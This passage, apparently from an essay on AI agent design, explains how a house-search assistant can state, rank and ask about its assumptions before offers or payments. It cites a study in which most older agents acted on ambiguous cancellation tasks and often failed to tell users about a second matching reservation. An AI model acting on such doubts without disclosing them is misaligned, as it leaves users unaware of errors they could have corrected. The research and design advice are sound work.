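| Before the search | Whether the reading is what they meant | The one or two readings that affect the most houses | They can't yet see what difference it makes |
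| Beside a result | Whether this house is an acceptable example | Readings and missing facts that affect this house | Excluded houses have no result to put a note beside |
| Before an offer or payment | Whether they can accept what is still uncertain | Unconfirmed readings and unverified facts | They may have spent months on the wrong houses |

Correcting an assumption before the search takes almost no work, and the couple still have their request in mind. But a list of assumptions is easy to approve without reading, like the questionnaires ChatGPT shows with the answers already ticked. The assistant can make the choice more concrete by running a trial search first and showing how many houses each interpretation would rule out.

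A stated assumption can be very short when it appears beside a result. "11 minutes' walk from the station, which I took as 'town'" gives the couple a fact about the house and a chance to object. If all three assumptions were repeated under all ten houses, the couple would soon learn to skip the notes. The assistant should mention only what is particular to each house, such as a missing floor plan, and put the near miss at the end of the list.

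The standard should be stricter before payment. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* that an agent may act only if it has dealt with every claim the action depends on, by observing that the claim is true, getting the user's answer, or telling the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. The couple may be able to withdraw an offer, depending on the contract, but the assistant shouldn't rely on that for a $600,000 purchase. Before they make an offer, it should tell them that the noise figure comes from a map and nobody has measured the noise in the bedroom, and that it compared their limit with the asking price without adding repairs. For a car, it might say that it took "solid" to mean a high crash rating and that the buyer hasn't yet driven this one.

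Developers can't count on agents to make these disclosures unprompted. Zhao and colleagues gave agents tasks such as cancelling a reservation, where a search showed one match but indicated that a second existed. In one test, 13 older agents had a tool for undoing the action. Twelve of them acted in some runs, and 11 of the 12 told the user about the second match in at most half of those runs. The newest Claude and GPT models never acted in the main experiment when the search indicated a second match, but they weren't tested with the undo tool. A developer can avoid the problem by making the disclosure a fixed step before payment, so that it doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

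### When the list is too long to read

Most people skip long lists, and a home search involves dozens of assumptions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed their display to make checking easier, but several participants still felt overwhelmed by the amount to verify. One expected to check only some of the requirements in everyday use but was glad to have them. If the couple react the same way, the list may reassure them without leading them to correct any errors, while the company can point out that it disclosed everything.

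Cutting the list to three helps, and one participant in an earlier study suggested putting the most important assumptions first. The assistant can improve on the table's order by ranking each assumption by the number of houses that change multiplied by the chance that its reading is wrong. If that chance is 40% for "town", 30% for "calm" and 50% for "full of light", the scores are 3.2, 1.5 and 1.0. The order stays the same here, but a reading the couple have already confirmed would drop to the bottom however many houses it affects.

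When the display showed few or no assumptions, two participants suspected that it had left something out. The assistant can therefore show three assumptions and add a link such as "14 smaller assumptions". It should also show the couple the number of houses removed rather than green ticks, which are less informative and which the researchers think may have contributed to people's false confidence.

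Some assumptions should be questions. Ram and colleagues distinguish systems that fill in a detail and let the user edit it from systems that stop and ask the user to confirm or correct it. Filling in the detail works when almost any reasonable choice would do, as with the order of the brighter houses. Asking is better when the user has a particular answer in mind, because a wrong guess looks the same as a right one until someone asks. The couple know which part of town they meant, and the assistant's guess about it affects eight of the ten houses, so the assistant should ask, even though developers' guidance often allows a stated assumption. People check less carefully after answering a question, so the assistant should verify the walking times itself.

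If the couple haven't confirmed or changed the assistant's reading of "calm" by the time they try to book a visit, the assistant shouldn't take their silence as agreement. Before they spend a Saturday on the visit, it can ask each of them whether they meant quiet, privacy or both.
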